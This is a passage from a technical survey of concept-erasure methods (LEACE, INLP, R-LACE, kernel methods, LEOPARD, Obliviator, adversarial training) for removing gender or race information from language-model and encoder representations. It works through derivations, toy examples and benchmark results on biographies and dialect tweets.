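Both groups have a mean of 0, so x linearly guards gender in the sense of the theorem. A logistic regression trained to its optimum gives x no weight. Yet the rule "predict woman if x is above 0" is also a linear classifier, and it is correct for 90% of the people.

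For the same reason, linear guardedness does not guarantee demographic parity. Belrose and colleagues prove that every linear score has the same average in both groups, which they call statistical parity. But decisions usually depend on whether a score exceeds a threshold. A program that accepts everyone whose x is above 0 would accept 90% of the women and 10% of the men.

Ravfogel and colleagues' 2020 definition of linear guarding is based on accuracy and would rule out this example, but the closed-form method described next does not. Such extreme cases seem to be rare in high-dimensional vectors from real encoders. Linear accuracy usually falls to about chance on the data used for fitting, but a developer should check it.

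### LEACE: the smallest edit that works

Many matrices satisfy Pc = 0, including the one that maps every vector to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the solution with the smallest average squared distance between the original vector x and the edited vector x′. Belrose and colleagues derive a formula for it:

x′ = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

W is the pseudoinverse of the square root of Σ, and W⁺ reverses it. (A pseudoinverse is the ordinary inverse wherever that exists.) Q is the perpendicular projection onto the direction Wc. The formula makes three moves:

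1. **Whiten.** Subtract the mean μ and multiply by W. The entries now have variance 1 and no correlation with one another.
2. **Project.** Pick out the component along Wc, the only direction that still covaries with the attribute.
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply this component by W⁺ to return it to the original scale, and subtract it from x.

For an attribute with two values, the formula simplifies to

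x′ = x − cÂ/v, where Â = c·Σ⁻¹(x − μ) and v = c·Σ⁻¹c.

Apart from an additive constant, Â is the ordinary linear regression prediction of A from x. LEACE subtracts from each entry of x the part that a second linear regression predicts from Â. The result, x′, has no covariance with A. The covariance with A is c for x and v for Â, so for x′ it is c − cv/v = 0.

The developer needs attribute labels to fit the formula but not to apply it to a new person, because Â is computed from the person's vector. If the developer knows each new person's attribute, they can make an even smaller edit by subtracting the person's group mean from x and adding the overall mean.

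INLP and R-LACE both use orthogonal projections, which move each vector to the nearest point of a given subspace. This is not necessarily the smallest edit that achieves linear guardedness, because guardedness determines only which direction must be removed, not the subspace in which the vectors end up. LEACE uses this freedom to restore as much of the erased component as it can from other components that correlate with it. Whitening removes those correlations, so an orthogonal projection is optimal in the whitened space. The same formula minimizes the edit for every distance defined by an inner product, so the developer does not have to choose one.

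### The toy example in closed form

LEACE solves Zhang and colleagues' toy example by hand. The variance of r is 0.25, because its two values are equally likely. The noise in u adds 2, so the variance of u is 2.25, and its covariance with r is 0.25. With x = (r, u), this gives

μ = (0.5, 0.5), c = (0.25, 0.25), and Σ with rows (0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 2.25).

The vector c is also the first column of Σ, so Σ⁻¹c = (1, 0). This gives Â = r − 0.5 and v = 0.25. The edited vector is

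x′ = (r, u) − (1, 1)(r − 0.5) = (0.5, u − r + 0.5).

The first entry is now the same for everyone, and the second contains u − r, the quantity that adversarial training learned. Zhang and colleagues' debiased model was roughly σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). A logistic regression on x′ with a weight of 0.6 on the second entry and a constant of 0.3 gives exactly this formula.

A perpendicular projection along (1, 1) also keeps u − r, but it moves the vectors further. When applied to the centered data, with the mean added back afterwards, it has an average squared edit of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for LEACE.

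In this example, x′ is fully independent of r because the two groups differed only in their means. If the noise in u were larger for people with r = 1, LEACE would still equalize the means, and no linear predictor could beat a constant guess under a convex loss. But values of u − r far from zero would be more common among people with r = 1, and a nonlinear attacker could use that to predict r.

### Frozen BERT on the biographies

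All three methods have results on Bias in Bios with vectors from a frozen BERT. The TPR gap here is the root mean square over the 28 professions, in percentage points:

| Method | Profession accuracy, before and after | TPR gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, 300 rounds | 80.9%, 75.2% | 18.4, 9.5 |
| R-LACE, one direction | 79.1%, 78.9% | 14.5, 10.9 |
| LEACE, original classifier | 79.3%, 77.3% | 19.8, 8.4 |
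| LEACE, classifier retrained | 79.3%, 78.1% | 19.8, 15.8 |

The rows come from three papers whose untreated models already differ by up to 5.3 points in the TPR gap, so small differences between the methods mean little. INLP clearly lost the most accuracy, probably because its 300 rounds also removed features that help predict professions. SPLINCE, a 2025 method analyzed in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), protects such features by preserving the vectors' covariance with the main-task label.

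LEACE lowered accuracy by 2 points and cut the TPR gap from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. These figures presumably come from the classifier trained before the edit. Belrose and colleagues describe it as fitted to the edited vectors, but they then report that refitting it to those vectors changes the results.

Retraining the profession classifier raised accuracy by only 0.8 points but nearly doubled the gap, to 0.158, so most of the gain in fairness depended on keeping the old classifier. This is probably because LEACE equalizes the average vectors of men and women overall but not within each profession, and a retrained classifier can exploit the differences that remain. INLP's gender classifiers were trained within professions, and its gap stayed at 9.5 points even though Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the last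 layer.

Belrose and colleagues found that only LEACE changed the vectors little while leaving a logistic regression no better at predicting gender than always guessing the larger group. R-LACE came close. LEACE was also about 100 times faster than R-LACE because it needs no gradient-based training. It uses only means and covariances, which a program can update batch by batch without storing all the vectors.

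### Removing an attribute from every layer

Keeping each edit small matters more when there are many edits. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the input of every layer of several language models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the edits in layer order, because editing one layer changes the vectors that reach the next.

"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" uses LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from language models' representations and measures how well the models still predict text, in bits per byte (lower is better). For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the score rose from 0.69 to 1.73. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the damage came from losing part-of-speech information, not from the editing itself. SAL, which removes the same kind of information with an orthogonal projection, raised the score to 3.24,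 worse than predicting text from character or word-piece frequencies alone (2.90).

Because LEACE's projection need not be perpendicular, it can also make vectors longer. At certain layers of some models, the vectors grew until the output was no longer a valid number. Belrose and colleagues solved this by mixing in some of the perpendicular projection whenever LEACE would increase the vectors' total variance. The mixture still satisfies Pc = 0, so it keeps the guarantee.

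### Nonlinear attackers and new data

After R-LACE had brought the accuracy of linear gender prediction on GloVe close to 50%, Ravfogel and colleagues trained two nonlinear classifiers on the same vectors, a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary and a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units. Both recovered gender with more than 90% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, which removed many more dimensions than R-LACE, the support vector machine did no better than chance, but a similar network still reached 85.0%. INLP had destroyed some of the nonlinear information, but far from all of it.

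Recent encoders show the same pattern. *TEMPER* (2026) applied LEACE to face recognition vectors of 512 numbers, after which the group means on the training data agreed to within 10⁻¹³. Attackers then scored as follows:

| | Linear attacker | Neural network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 48.0% | 96.0% | 50% |
| Ethnicity (four groups) | 26.0% | 89.5% | 25% |

Reducing the vectors to their 22 main directions before applying LEACE lowered the network's accuracy on gender to 55.5%. But the reduction alone lowered it almost as far, so LEACE added very little against this attacker. The reduction also cut the share of correct face matches from 97.6% to 80.9%.

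Even the linear guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the formula. In a new sample, the group means will differ slightly. He and colleagues show that for a strong attribute signal, the squared difference between the means in whitened coordinates is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of people used for fitting. Doubling the sample therefore halves the squared difference, and vectors with more dimensions need more data.

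A larger problem can arise when LEACE is fitted to one kind of vector and applied to another. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a linear classifier on chest X-ray vectors from the encoder RAD-DINO still predicted sex with an AUC of 68.3% after LEACE, and a neural network reached 99.4%. One possible explanation for the linear result is that the researchers fitted LEACE to single records but tested it on averages over each patient's records. Disparities between age groups shrank after linear information about age was removed, so an edit can improve decisions even when the attribute remains recoverable.

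Ravfogel and colleagues recommend passing the cleaned vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network. This restriction is easy to violate by accident, because a classifier that chooses among several professions usually converts its scores into probabilities with softmax, which is nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues point out that another classifier may recover the attribute from these probabilities.

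Researchers have tried to extend linear erasure with kernels, functions that stand in for a large set of nonlinear features. But according to Belrose and colleagues, removal with one kernel does not protect well against attackers that use another. They conjecture that blocking every nonlinear attacker without damaging the vectors requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. They suspect that in the worst case, where the vectors contain gender in encrypted form, erasing it would be at least as hard as breaking the encryption.

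## Nonlinear removal from a fixed encoder: density matching and Obliviator

A small change to Zhang and colleagues' toy example shows that linear removal can leave the groups with different variances. In the original, u was the attribute r plus noise with variance 2, half of which came from measurement error. In the changed version, the measurement error has variance 1 when r is 0 and 4 when r is 1. LEACE, the smallest edit that equalizes the group means, still reduces the vector (r, u) to u − r plus a constant. The mean of u − r is 0 in both groups, but its variance is 2 when r is 0 and 5 when r is 1.

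The absolute value of u − r exceeds 1.75 for 43% of people with r = 1 and for 22% of those with r = 0. An attacker who guesses r = 1 above this threshold and r = 0 below it is right about 61% of the time, and no other rule does better.

A nonlinear edit can close the gap. Let

z = (u − r) / √(2 + 3r),

which divides u − r by its standard deviation in the person's own group. Now z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, so it contains no information about r. It also keeps everything else, because anyone who knows r and z can compute u. No linear edit achieves this. A linear combination of r and u has equal means only if it is a multiple of u − r, and then its variances differ.

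Nobody knows such a formula for a real encoder's vectors, so the methods below have to learn the edit from vectors and their attribute labels.

### Kernelized erasure

A kernel κ(x, x′) measures the similarity of two vectors and equals the dot product of two longer feature vectors, Φ(x) and Φ(x′). Many linear methods use only the dot products between data vectors, so replacing these with a kernel applies the method to the feature vectors. If the features include the squares of the original coordinates, a linear classifier can detect the unequal variances in the toy example.

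Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, applied this idea to R-LACE, the game between a linear predictor and a projection:

1. Approximate Φ(x) with 1,024 numbers.
2. Play the R-LACE game on these features and remove one direction.
3. Train a network with two hidden layers to turn x into a new vector of the same length, whose features match the cleaned ones.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on gender in GloVe word embeddings. Before removal, attackers with any of the kernels predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. After removal, an attacker using the same kernel and settings as the removal averaged between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. But the removal did not protect against other kinds of attacker. After removal with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial attacker with the same settings reached 59%, while one with different settings reached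 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel was used for removal, and combining several kernels didn't help.

For example, suppose x is −1 or 1 with equal probability for men. For women, it is 0 with probability 75%, and −2 or 2 with probability 12.5% each. In both groups x averages 0 and x² averages 1, so by the theorem behind LEACE, no predictor of gender linear in x and x² has a lower log-loss than a constant guess. But x⁴ averages 1 for men and 4 for women, and a network can identify everyone's gender by checking whether |x| equals 1.

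The edit lowered profession accuracy on BERT's vectors for the biographies only slightly, from 76.9% to 74.2%. It also reduced a measure of how strongly the word embeddings associate men's names with science and women's with art, from 1.56 to about 0.74. The linear kernel reduced that measure as much as the other kernels did, so nonlinear removal brought no extra benefit for this kind of bias.

### FaRM and KRaM

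FaRM (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) and its kernelized successor KRaM (2023) train a network to rewrite the vectors. Both draw on rate-distortion theory, which studies how many bits it takes to store data to within a given error. More spread-out vectors need more bits. FaRM and KRaM spread out the vectors within each group, so that two people of the same gender no longer have more similar vectors than two people of different genders.

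Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, object that a nonlinear function may distort information unrelated to the attribute. They also argue that removal has to be irreversible, but these networks compute invertible functions that become nearly irreversible only through training.

### Density matching

Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, LEOPARD, returns to an orthogonal projection, which is linear and irreversible by construction. It keeps k of the vector's d dimensions, chosen so that the two groups' entire distributions match, not just their means.

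Write the projection as P = UUᵀ, where U is a matrix with d rows and k columns. Training minimizes

MMD² between the two groups' projected vectors + γ‖UᵀU − I‖².

The second term keeps UUᵀ close to a true projection. The first is the maximum mean discrepancy, which Louizos and colleagues had used to train an encoder. It can be computed from a kernel:

MMD² = (average κ within group 0) + (average κ within group 1) − 2 × (average κ between the groups).

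With the Gaussian kernel κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), it is zero only if the distributions are identical. In the altered toy example, the average squared distance between two people's values of u − r is 7. Setting σ² to 7 gives

0.7977 + 0.6417 − 2 × 0.7071 = 0.0252,

so the MMD detects the unequal variances. LEOPARD adds up five Gaussian kernels of different widths, which makes it sensitive to differences at several scales. The algorithm has four steps, of which the first is optional:

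1. Equalize the group means with a perpendicular version of LEACE, and continue in the remaining dimensions.
2. Start with a U that simply keeps the first k entries of the vector.
3. Compute the loss on a large batch, such as 8,192 biographies, and adjust U by gradient descent. Repeat for a fixed number of passes through the data.
4. Replace UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection.

Training changes only U, leaves the encoder fixed, and uses no main-task labels. A smaller k removes more of the attribute, but also more of the other information in the representation.

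For the biographies, Saillenfest and Lemberger used vectors from a frozen BERT. For the dialect tweets, they used vectors from a DeepMoji encoder that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to predict sentiment. The attackers were neural networks:

| | Gender attacker, biographies | Profession accuracy | Race attacker, tweets | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
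| LEACE | 98.6% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 75.7% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| LEACE + LEOPARD, larger k (250; 50) | 59.7% | 70.1% | 67.6% | 71.8% |
| LEACE + LEOPARD, smaller k (150; 15) | 55.9% | 65.5% | 57.2% | 70.2% |
| Chance | 53.5% | | 50% | |

On the biographies, density matching with k = 150 hid gender about as well as KRaM and kept 14 points more profession accuracy. On the tweets, FaRM and KRaM hid race better than density matching and kept more sentiment accuracy. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute the tweet result to the limits of a linear edit, which has to discard many dimensions when the attribute is encoded nonlinearly. The altered toy example is an extreme case, since no projection that keeps anything can make the groups identical.

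Applying LEACE first lowered the attacker's score on the biographies from 82.1% to 55.9% with k = 150. A strong linear signal, which LEACE removes in one step, is apparently hard to remove by matching distributions with gradient descent.

With k = 250, the TPR gap on the biographies fell from 15.6 points to 10.6. KRaM reduced it to 6.5, but the profession classifier was then right only half the time. When a classifier finds few members of most professions, the gap can't be as large.

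### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, replace the projection with a series of small neural networks and measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC adds up the squared covariances between the features of one variable and those of another. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two variables are independent.

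For two groups, HSIC and MMD measure the same thing. The proof of the LEACE theorem used the formula c = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) for the covariance between the vectors and an attribute coded as 0 or 1. The formula also holds for features, so

HSIC = ‖c‖² = p²(1 − p)² · MMD².

(A different kernel for the attribute only changes the constant.) Obliviator and LEOPARD therefore penalize the same dependence on a binary attribute. They differ in the kind of edit they allow and in how they preserve the other information.

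Obliviator works in rounds. Let xᵢ be the input to round i, so that x₁ is the encoder's original vector x. Each round has two steps:

1. Train a new network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Its output z should minimize HSIC(z, A) − τ₁HSIC(z, x) − τ₂HSIC(z, xᵢ) − τ₃HSIC(z, Y). The first term removes the attribute, and the others reward z for staying informative about the original vector, the round's input and the main-task label. Without task labels, drop the last term.
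2. Hold z fixed and look for functions of z that have no covariance with the attribute but as much as possible with x, xᵢ and, if available, Y. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it needs no gradient descent. The values of the best functions form xᵢ₊₁, the input to the next round.

The developer stops when attackers do hardly better than always guessing the larger group. The language model stays fixed throughout.

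Kernelized erasure removes the attribute from the features of x, which protects only against attackers that are linear in those features. Obliviator instead computes the kernel on the network's output. The kernel then stands in for a nonlinear attacker working on the edited representation, which is the threat the developer is worried about.

Removing gender in one round didn't work. Akbari and colleagues trained single networks with one or four hidden layers on the first step alone. The attacker's accuracy and the profession accuracy both fell at first, then leveled off and began to oscillate before gender was fully removed.

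The full Obliviator method was tested on vectors from BERT, GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, and on DeepMoji's vectors for the tweets. With frozen BERT and no task labels, the best older method left the attacker's accuracy 12 points above chance on the mention-prediction task, 9 points above on sentiment and 8 points above on the biographies. Obliviator brought the attacker's accuracy close to chance on all three. On DeepMoji's vectors for balanced tweets, again without task labels, it lowered the race attacker's accuracy to 55%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%.

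### What complete protection costs

The last few points of leakage take the longest to remove. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, without profession labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to reduce the gender attacker's accuracy from 99.4% to 70%. Getting from 60% to chance took 324 seconds, two thirds of the total. Main-task accuracy also falls most toward the end, when the remaining traces of gender are the ones most entangled with profession.

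With task labels, Obliviator removed race from BERT's vectors for the tweets with very little loss in predicting mentions or sentiment. The loss was clearly larger without them. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to HSIC adding up all dependencies into one number. If the main task accounts for only a small part of what x contains, the network can discard that part and still score well on HSIC(z, x). A separate term for Y prevents this. On the biographies, labels helped less at first, perhaps because 28 professions account for more of the vector than a yes-or-no label does. They helped more as removal progressed.

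How much profession accuracy is lost also depends on the encoder. GPT-2 gave results similar to BERT's, while Llama and DeepSeek lost less accuracy at the same leakage. With DeepSeek's vectors and the profession labels, accuracy had fallen only mildly by the time gender was gone. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss reflects how a particular model stores gender and profession, not necessarily a link between the two in the world. That can't be the whole explanation for the biographies, because men and women are unevenly distributed across the professions, so making the vectors fully independent of gender reduces accuracy somewhat with any encoder.

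### Reconstruction instead of HSIC

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) keep Obliviator's first term but replace the terms that preserve information. They argue that HSIC(z, x) is a poor measure of how much information z contains. Shrinking z toward zero lowers HSIC(z, x) but loses no information, since z can be scaled back up.

Their method trains an encoding network that turns x into a vector z of 512 numbers, and a decoder that receives z and the attribute A. The loss is

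‖x − Dec(z, A)‖² + λ HSIC(z, A).

As in Wang and colleagues' digit experiments, the decoder receives the attribute A separately, so z doesn't have to contain it. If reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of A, then no other function of x that is independent of A contains more information about x. The formula z = (u − r)/√(2 + 3r) from the toy example meets both conditions. The proof assumes that everything else in x is independent of A, which is not true for gender and profession.

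Simai and colleagues compared the two methods on the biographies, at about the same gender accuracy for each language model. The figures are approximate, and Obliviator's range covers its versions with and without profession labels:

| Language model | Gender attacker | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56% to 61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56% to 65% | 70% |
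| DeepSeek | 57% | 50% to 70% | 76% |
| Llama | 63% | 66% to 74% | 81% |

The autoencoder kept more profession accuracy in every row, although it used no profession labels. On the tweets, it matched the version of Obliviator with task labels when predicting mentions, and did better on sentiment when leakage was low. The autoencoder's developers ran Obliviator themselves and report the best of five training runs for each method. Still, the 13-point gap on BERT is probably too large to come from tuning alone, which suggests that much of the accuracy loss Akbari and colleagues measured comes from their method rather than from nonlinear protection in general.

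### A new network on top of a fixed encoder

All these methods are post-hoc in that they need only vectors and attribute labels. But LEOPARD learns a single matrix, while Obliviator trains up to 15 networks in sequence. If those networks count as part of the encoder, the developer has in effect trained its last layers. The same is true of Knobbout's stacked networks, which were trained with an adversary. The only real restriction is that the lower layers cannot change.

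Akbari and colleagues also tested lifting this restriction by fine-tuning BERT on the main task before running Obliviator. This made the task information easier to preserve. At one stage on the biographies, the attacker predicted gender with about 60% accuracy, while profession accuracy was still about 85%. But fine-tuning requires access to the encoder's weights.

The output of such a network is also harder to reuse. A projection returns vectors in the original space, which later layers of the same model can still process. At the stage just described, Obliviator's output had three numbers per person, which are useful only to a classifier trained on them.

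The autoencoder's decoder can map vectors back to the original space, but its errors can damage a language model's output. In an experiment on toxic language, Simai and colleagues replaced the final-layer vectors of Qwen2.5-7B with decoded ones, and the model no longer produced usable text. The text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is under the unedited model, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Passing the vectors through the autoencoder without changing the attribute did similar damage. Adding only the difference between two decoded versions to the original vector avoided most of the damage, but this method steers the model without erasing the attribute, because the original vector remains in place.

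### Attackers outside the tested classes

A kernel's width limits the scale of the differences it can detect. Suppose the third decimal of some entry is even for men and odd for women. A Gaussian kernel with a width of 1 treats 0.412 and 0.413 as nearly identical, so the MMD and HSIC are close to zero, even though an attacker that reads the third decimal can tell every man from every woman.

Akbari and colleagues found something similar. After they trained the single four-layer network, their neural attackers predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a very narrow kernel was about 80% accurate. When they compressed the same vectors with Obliviator's second step, the neural attackers did about as well as the support vector machine, so the vectors had still contained gender information in a form that the neural attackers had failed to learn.

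They therefore attack every version with three neural networks and seven support vector machines, and report the highest accuracy of the ten. Deeper networks and random forests did no better. They also checked whether a network with five hidden layers could memorize the gender of the people it was trained on. By the end of removal, even its training accuracy was close to chance, which is stronger evidence of removal than low accuracy on new people.

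Saillenfest and Lemberger used weaker attackers, the standard networks from the software library scikit-learn, trained for at most 20 passes. Simai and colleagues warn that the library's usual network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, underestimates leakage. The figures for density matching, and for FaRM and KRaM in the same table, may therefore be too optimistic.

None of these methods has a guarantee like LEACE's. An HSIC of exactly zero across the whole population would rule out every attacker, but Obliviator minimizes an estimate from a finite sample, using between 1,500 and 6,000 random features in place of the full kernel, and gradient descent may not reach the minimum. Akbari and colleagues call a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear removal an open problem. Simai and colleagues' theorem describes the perfect solution but doesn't show that training reaches it.

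## Direct comparisons on tweets and biographies

Most of the experiments so far tested one approach at a time, each with its own data, encoder and attackers. A few research groups have tested both on the same dialect tweets and biographies. They compared adversarial training by gradient reversal with a post-hoc method, usually INLP, which repeatedly removes the direction a linear classifier uses to predict the protected attribute.

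Most of these experiments kept the pretrained encoder fixed for both methods, so the adversary could change only a small network on top of it. Only one experiment, on BERT, let an adversary change the whole encoder.

### Three adversaries that have to differ

Elazar and Goldberg had found that five adversaries leave less leakage than one, but nothing in their method made the adversaries learn different rules. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, add a penalty on similarity. Each of their three adversaries is a small network whose next-to-last layer outputs 256 numbers per tweet. Let Hᵢ be the matrix of these numbers for adversary i, with one row per tweet in the batch. Besides their prediction losses, the adversaries minimize

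λ · Σ ‖HᵢᵀHⱼ‖², summed over all pairs with i ≠ j,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. Each entry of HᵢᵀHⱼ multiplies one column of Hᵢ by one column of Hⱼ, tweet by tweet, and adds up the products.

Suppose the batch has two tweets and each adversary outputs one number per tweet. If two adversaries both output (1, −1), the entry is 1 + 1 = 2 and the penalty is proportional to 2² = 4. If one outputs (1, −1) and the other (1, 1), the entry is 1 − 1 = 0 and there is no penalty. The penalty therefore pushes the adversaries to respond to different features of the vector. If λ is too large, the adversaries differ from one another but predict the attribute badly.

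Han and colleagues deliberately skewed the training tweets:

| | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| African-American English | 40% | 10% |
| Standard American English | 10% | 40% |

A model can predict sentiment in the training tweets with 80% accuracy from dialect alone. In the test set, each combination of sentiment and dialect makes up 25% of the tweets, so the same rule is right only half the time. Relying on dialect therefore lowers test accuracy, and a method that discourages it can raise test accuracy.

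The encoder was DeepMoji, which turns each tweet into 2,304 numbers. It stayed fixed, and only the two layers of 300 units above it were trainable. The attackers were linear classifiers that predicted race from either the last hidden layer or the model's output. These are averages over ten runs:

| | Sentiment accuracy | TPR gap | Attacker on hidden layer | Attacker on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
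| No removal | 71.59% | 31.81 | 85.56% | 70.09% |
| INLP | 68.54% | 25.13 | 66.64% | 66.19% |
| One adversary | 74.25% | 13.01 | 84.33% | 61.48% |
| Three adversaries, no penalty | 74.08% | 12.04 | 85.31% | 63.23% |
| Three adversaries with penalty | 74.52% | 8.42 | 84.52% | 61.09% |

INLP hid race far better in the hidden layer, where adversarial training barely hid it. But the adversarially trained models made fairer and more accurate decisions. Without the penalty, three adversaries did about as well as one. Adding the penalty lowered the TPR gap by another 3.6 points and cut its standard deviation from 3.5 points to 1.8.

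The TPR gap here covers only happy tweets. The gap for sad tweets was larger in every model, at 48.4 points without removal, 40.7 with INLP and 24.7 with the penalized ensemble.

The attacker on the output did worse as the decisions became fairer, because race is harder to guess from decisions that differ less between the groups. The test set has equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, so if the model predicts "happy" too often for African-American English, the demographic parity gap is the average of the gaps for happy and sad tweets. Without removal, this is (31.8 + 48.4) / 2 = 40.1 points. An attacker who guesses race from the decision is right with probability ½ + ½ × 0.401, or 70.1%, almost exactly the measured 70.09%. For INLP, the same calculation gives 66.5%, against a measured 66.2%. An attacker's accuracy on the hidden layer isn't tied to the decisions in this way, because the output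 layer can ignore the features the attacker uses there.

Han and colleagues conclude that none of the methods provides meaningful privacy, partly because the encoder is fixed. They believe an adversary must fine-tune the pretrained model itself to have any chance of producing an unbiased hidden representation.

### Nonlinear attackers

Linear attackers favor INLP, which is designed to defeat them. In their comparison of eight models, Shen and colleagues used neural networks as attackers instead. Their adversarial method was the same penalized ensemble of three, their tweets had the same skew, and their encoders (DeepMoji and BERT) were also fixed:

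| | Attacker, tweets | TPR gap, tweets | Attacker, biographies | TPR gap, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Three adversaries with penalty | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |

The adversarially trained network leaks less than the one treated with INLP on both datasets, but its leakage varies a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 6.0 points on the tweets and 4.6 on the biographies.

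The type of attacker may not be the only reason for the reversal. Shen and colleagues chose each method's settings for accuracy and a small TPR gap, not for low leakage, so they may have stopped INLP after fewer rounds. Either way, the order in the earlier table doesn't establish which route hides an attribute better in general. Neither method came close to hiding race or gender from a neural network.

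### Fine-tuning all of BERT

In their 2022 paper on R-LACE, Ravfogel and colleagues tested an adversary that could change the whole encoder. They fine-tuned BERT to predict professions from the biographies with no adversary, a linear adversary, or a neural adversary with a hidden layer of 300 units. The adversaries influenced the encoder through gradient reversal. Training lasted 30,000 batches of ten biographies, a little more than one pass through the training set.

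For the post-hoc route, they took the BERT that they had fine-tuned without an adversary, removed gender from its vectors with R-LACE or INLP, and retrained the last layer. The results are averages over five runs:

| | Gender attacker | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 96.89% | 85.12% | 12.3 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, R-LACE (one direction) | 54.59% | 85.09% | 11.7 |
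| Fine-tuned BERT, INLP (100 directions) | 53.04% | 84.98% | 11.3 |
| BERT fine-tuned against a linear adversary | 99.23% | 84.92% | 12.4 |
| BERT fine-tuned against a neural adversary | 99.57% | 84.87% | 12.8 |
| Always guessing the larger group | 53.52% | 30.0% | |

During training, the adversaries' accuracy fell below 55%, which researchers commonly take as a sign of success. New attackers still identified gender almost perfectly, and did slightly better than on BERT trained without an adversary. R-LACE lowered the attacker's accuracy by 42 points and profession accuracy by only 0.03 points, but it protects only against linear attackers.

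None of this had much effect on the decisions. The TPR gaps differ by at most 1.5 points, and their standard deviations are as high as 1.1 points. On a frozen BERT, R-LACE had cut the gap from 14.5 points to 10.9. Fine-tuning may explain the difference. The last vector of a fine-tuned encoder is already close to a decision about the profession. If that vector represents a female surgeon as less likely to be a surgeon, the error is part of the profession information, and removing a gender direction may leave it in place.

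The experiment doesn't strictly contradict Han and colleagues, who had called fine-tuning necessary, but not sufficient, for an unbiased representation. But it shows that adversarial training can fail completely even when the adversary has access to the whole encoder.

### Possible reasons for the failure

Explicit gender words in the biographies are one likely reason. Ravfogel and colleagues do not mention deleting names or pronouns from the texts. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted them, their best gender classifier reached only 68.2%, but it was also a much simpler model than BERT.

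Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence in *Fair Text Classification with Wasserstein Independence*. They trained gender classifiers on BERT vectors of entirely different texts and then applied them to the biographies. The training sets were EEC, a collection of generated sentences, and Marked Personas, a dataset built to study stereotypes in language models. The classifiers identified gender in the biographies with 98.1% and 98.4% accuracy. This suggests that they relied on words such as "she" and "his", since subtle features of professional biographies would be unlikely to transfer so well.

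A biography may contain a gendered pronoun in nearly every sentence, so an encoder that suppresses some of these cues still leaves many others. But explicit words can't be the whole explanation, because BERT could in principle learn to ignore a short list of pronouns, which seems easier than unlearning thousands of weak correlations.

The adversary's weakness probably mattered too. BERT has about 110 million weights, while an adversary with one hidden layer of 300 units that takes BERT's 768-number vector as input has about 230,000. The encoder may have changed faster than the adversary could adapt, as in the two-weight example, where the weights circled around zero.

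The way Ravfogel and colleagues selected the final model may also have contributed. They kept the version with the lowest loss on development data instead of training new attackers to choose between versions. Leakage can rise again late in training, as it did in Liu, Qu and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.1-8B.

On the tweets, Han and colleagues found that the gaps shrank as they raised the weight of the adversarial signal from 0.01 to about 1, but grew again once it reached about 16. Ravfogel and colleagues describe no search over this weight for BERT, so their result is strong evidence against using gradient reversal without tuning, but weaker evidence against adversarial fine-tuning in general.

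### Better tuning and balanced training data

In some comparisons, INLP appears to lose a lot of accuracy because the number of rounds was poorly chosen. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) report in *Balancing out Bias* that it lowered profession accuracy on the biographies from 82.3% to 70.5%, while cutting the TPR gap from 16.0 points to 6.7. They later acknowledged that both INLP and the penalized ensemble do better with more tuning.

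That tuning took place in fairlib, the software library, whose developers ran nine models under one procedure. On the biographies, the procedure uses a frozen BERT with a three-layer network on top, according to Leteno and colleagues. The TPR gaps below are 100 minus the published fairness scores:

| | Accuracy, tweets | TPR gap, tweets | Accuracy, biographies | TPR gap, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
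| No removal | 72.3% | 38.8 | 82.3% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 73.3% | 14.4 | 82.3% | 11.4 |
| One adversary | 75.6% | 10.7 | 81.7% | 9.3 |
| Three adversaries with penalty | 75.6% | 9.6 | 81.9% | 9.4 |
| The same, with the task label | 75.0% | 9.1 | 81.9% | 11.0 |
| Balanced resampling | 75.4% | 12.3 | 83.8% | 9.5 |
| FairBatch | 75.1% | 9.5 | 82.2% | 10.5 |
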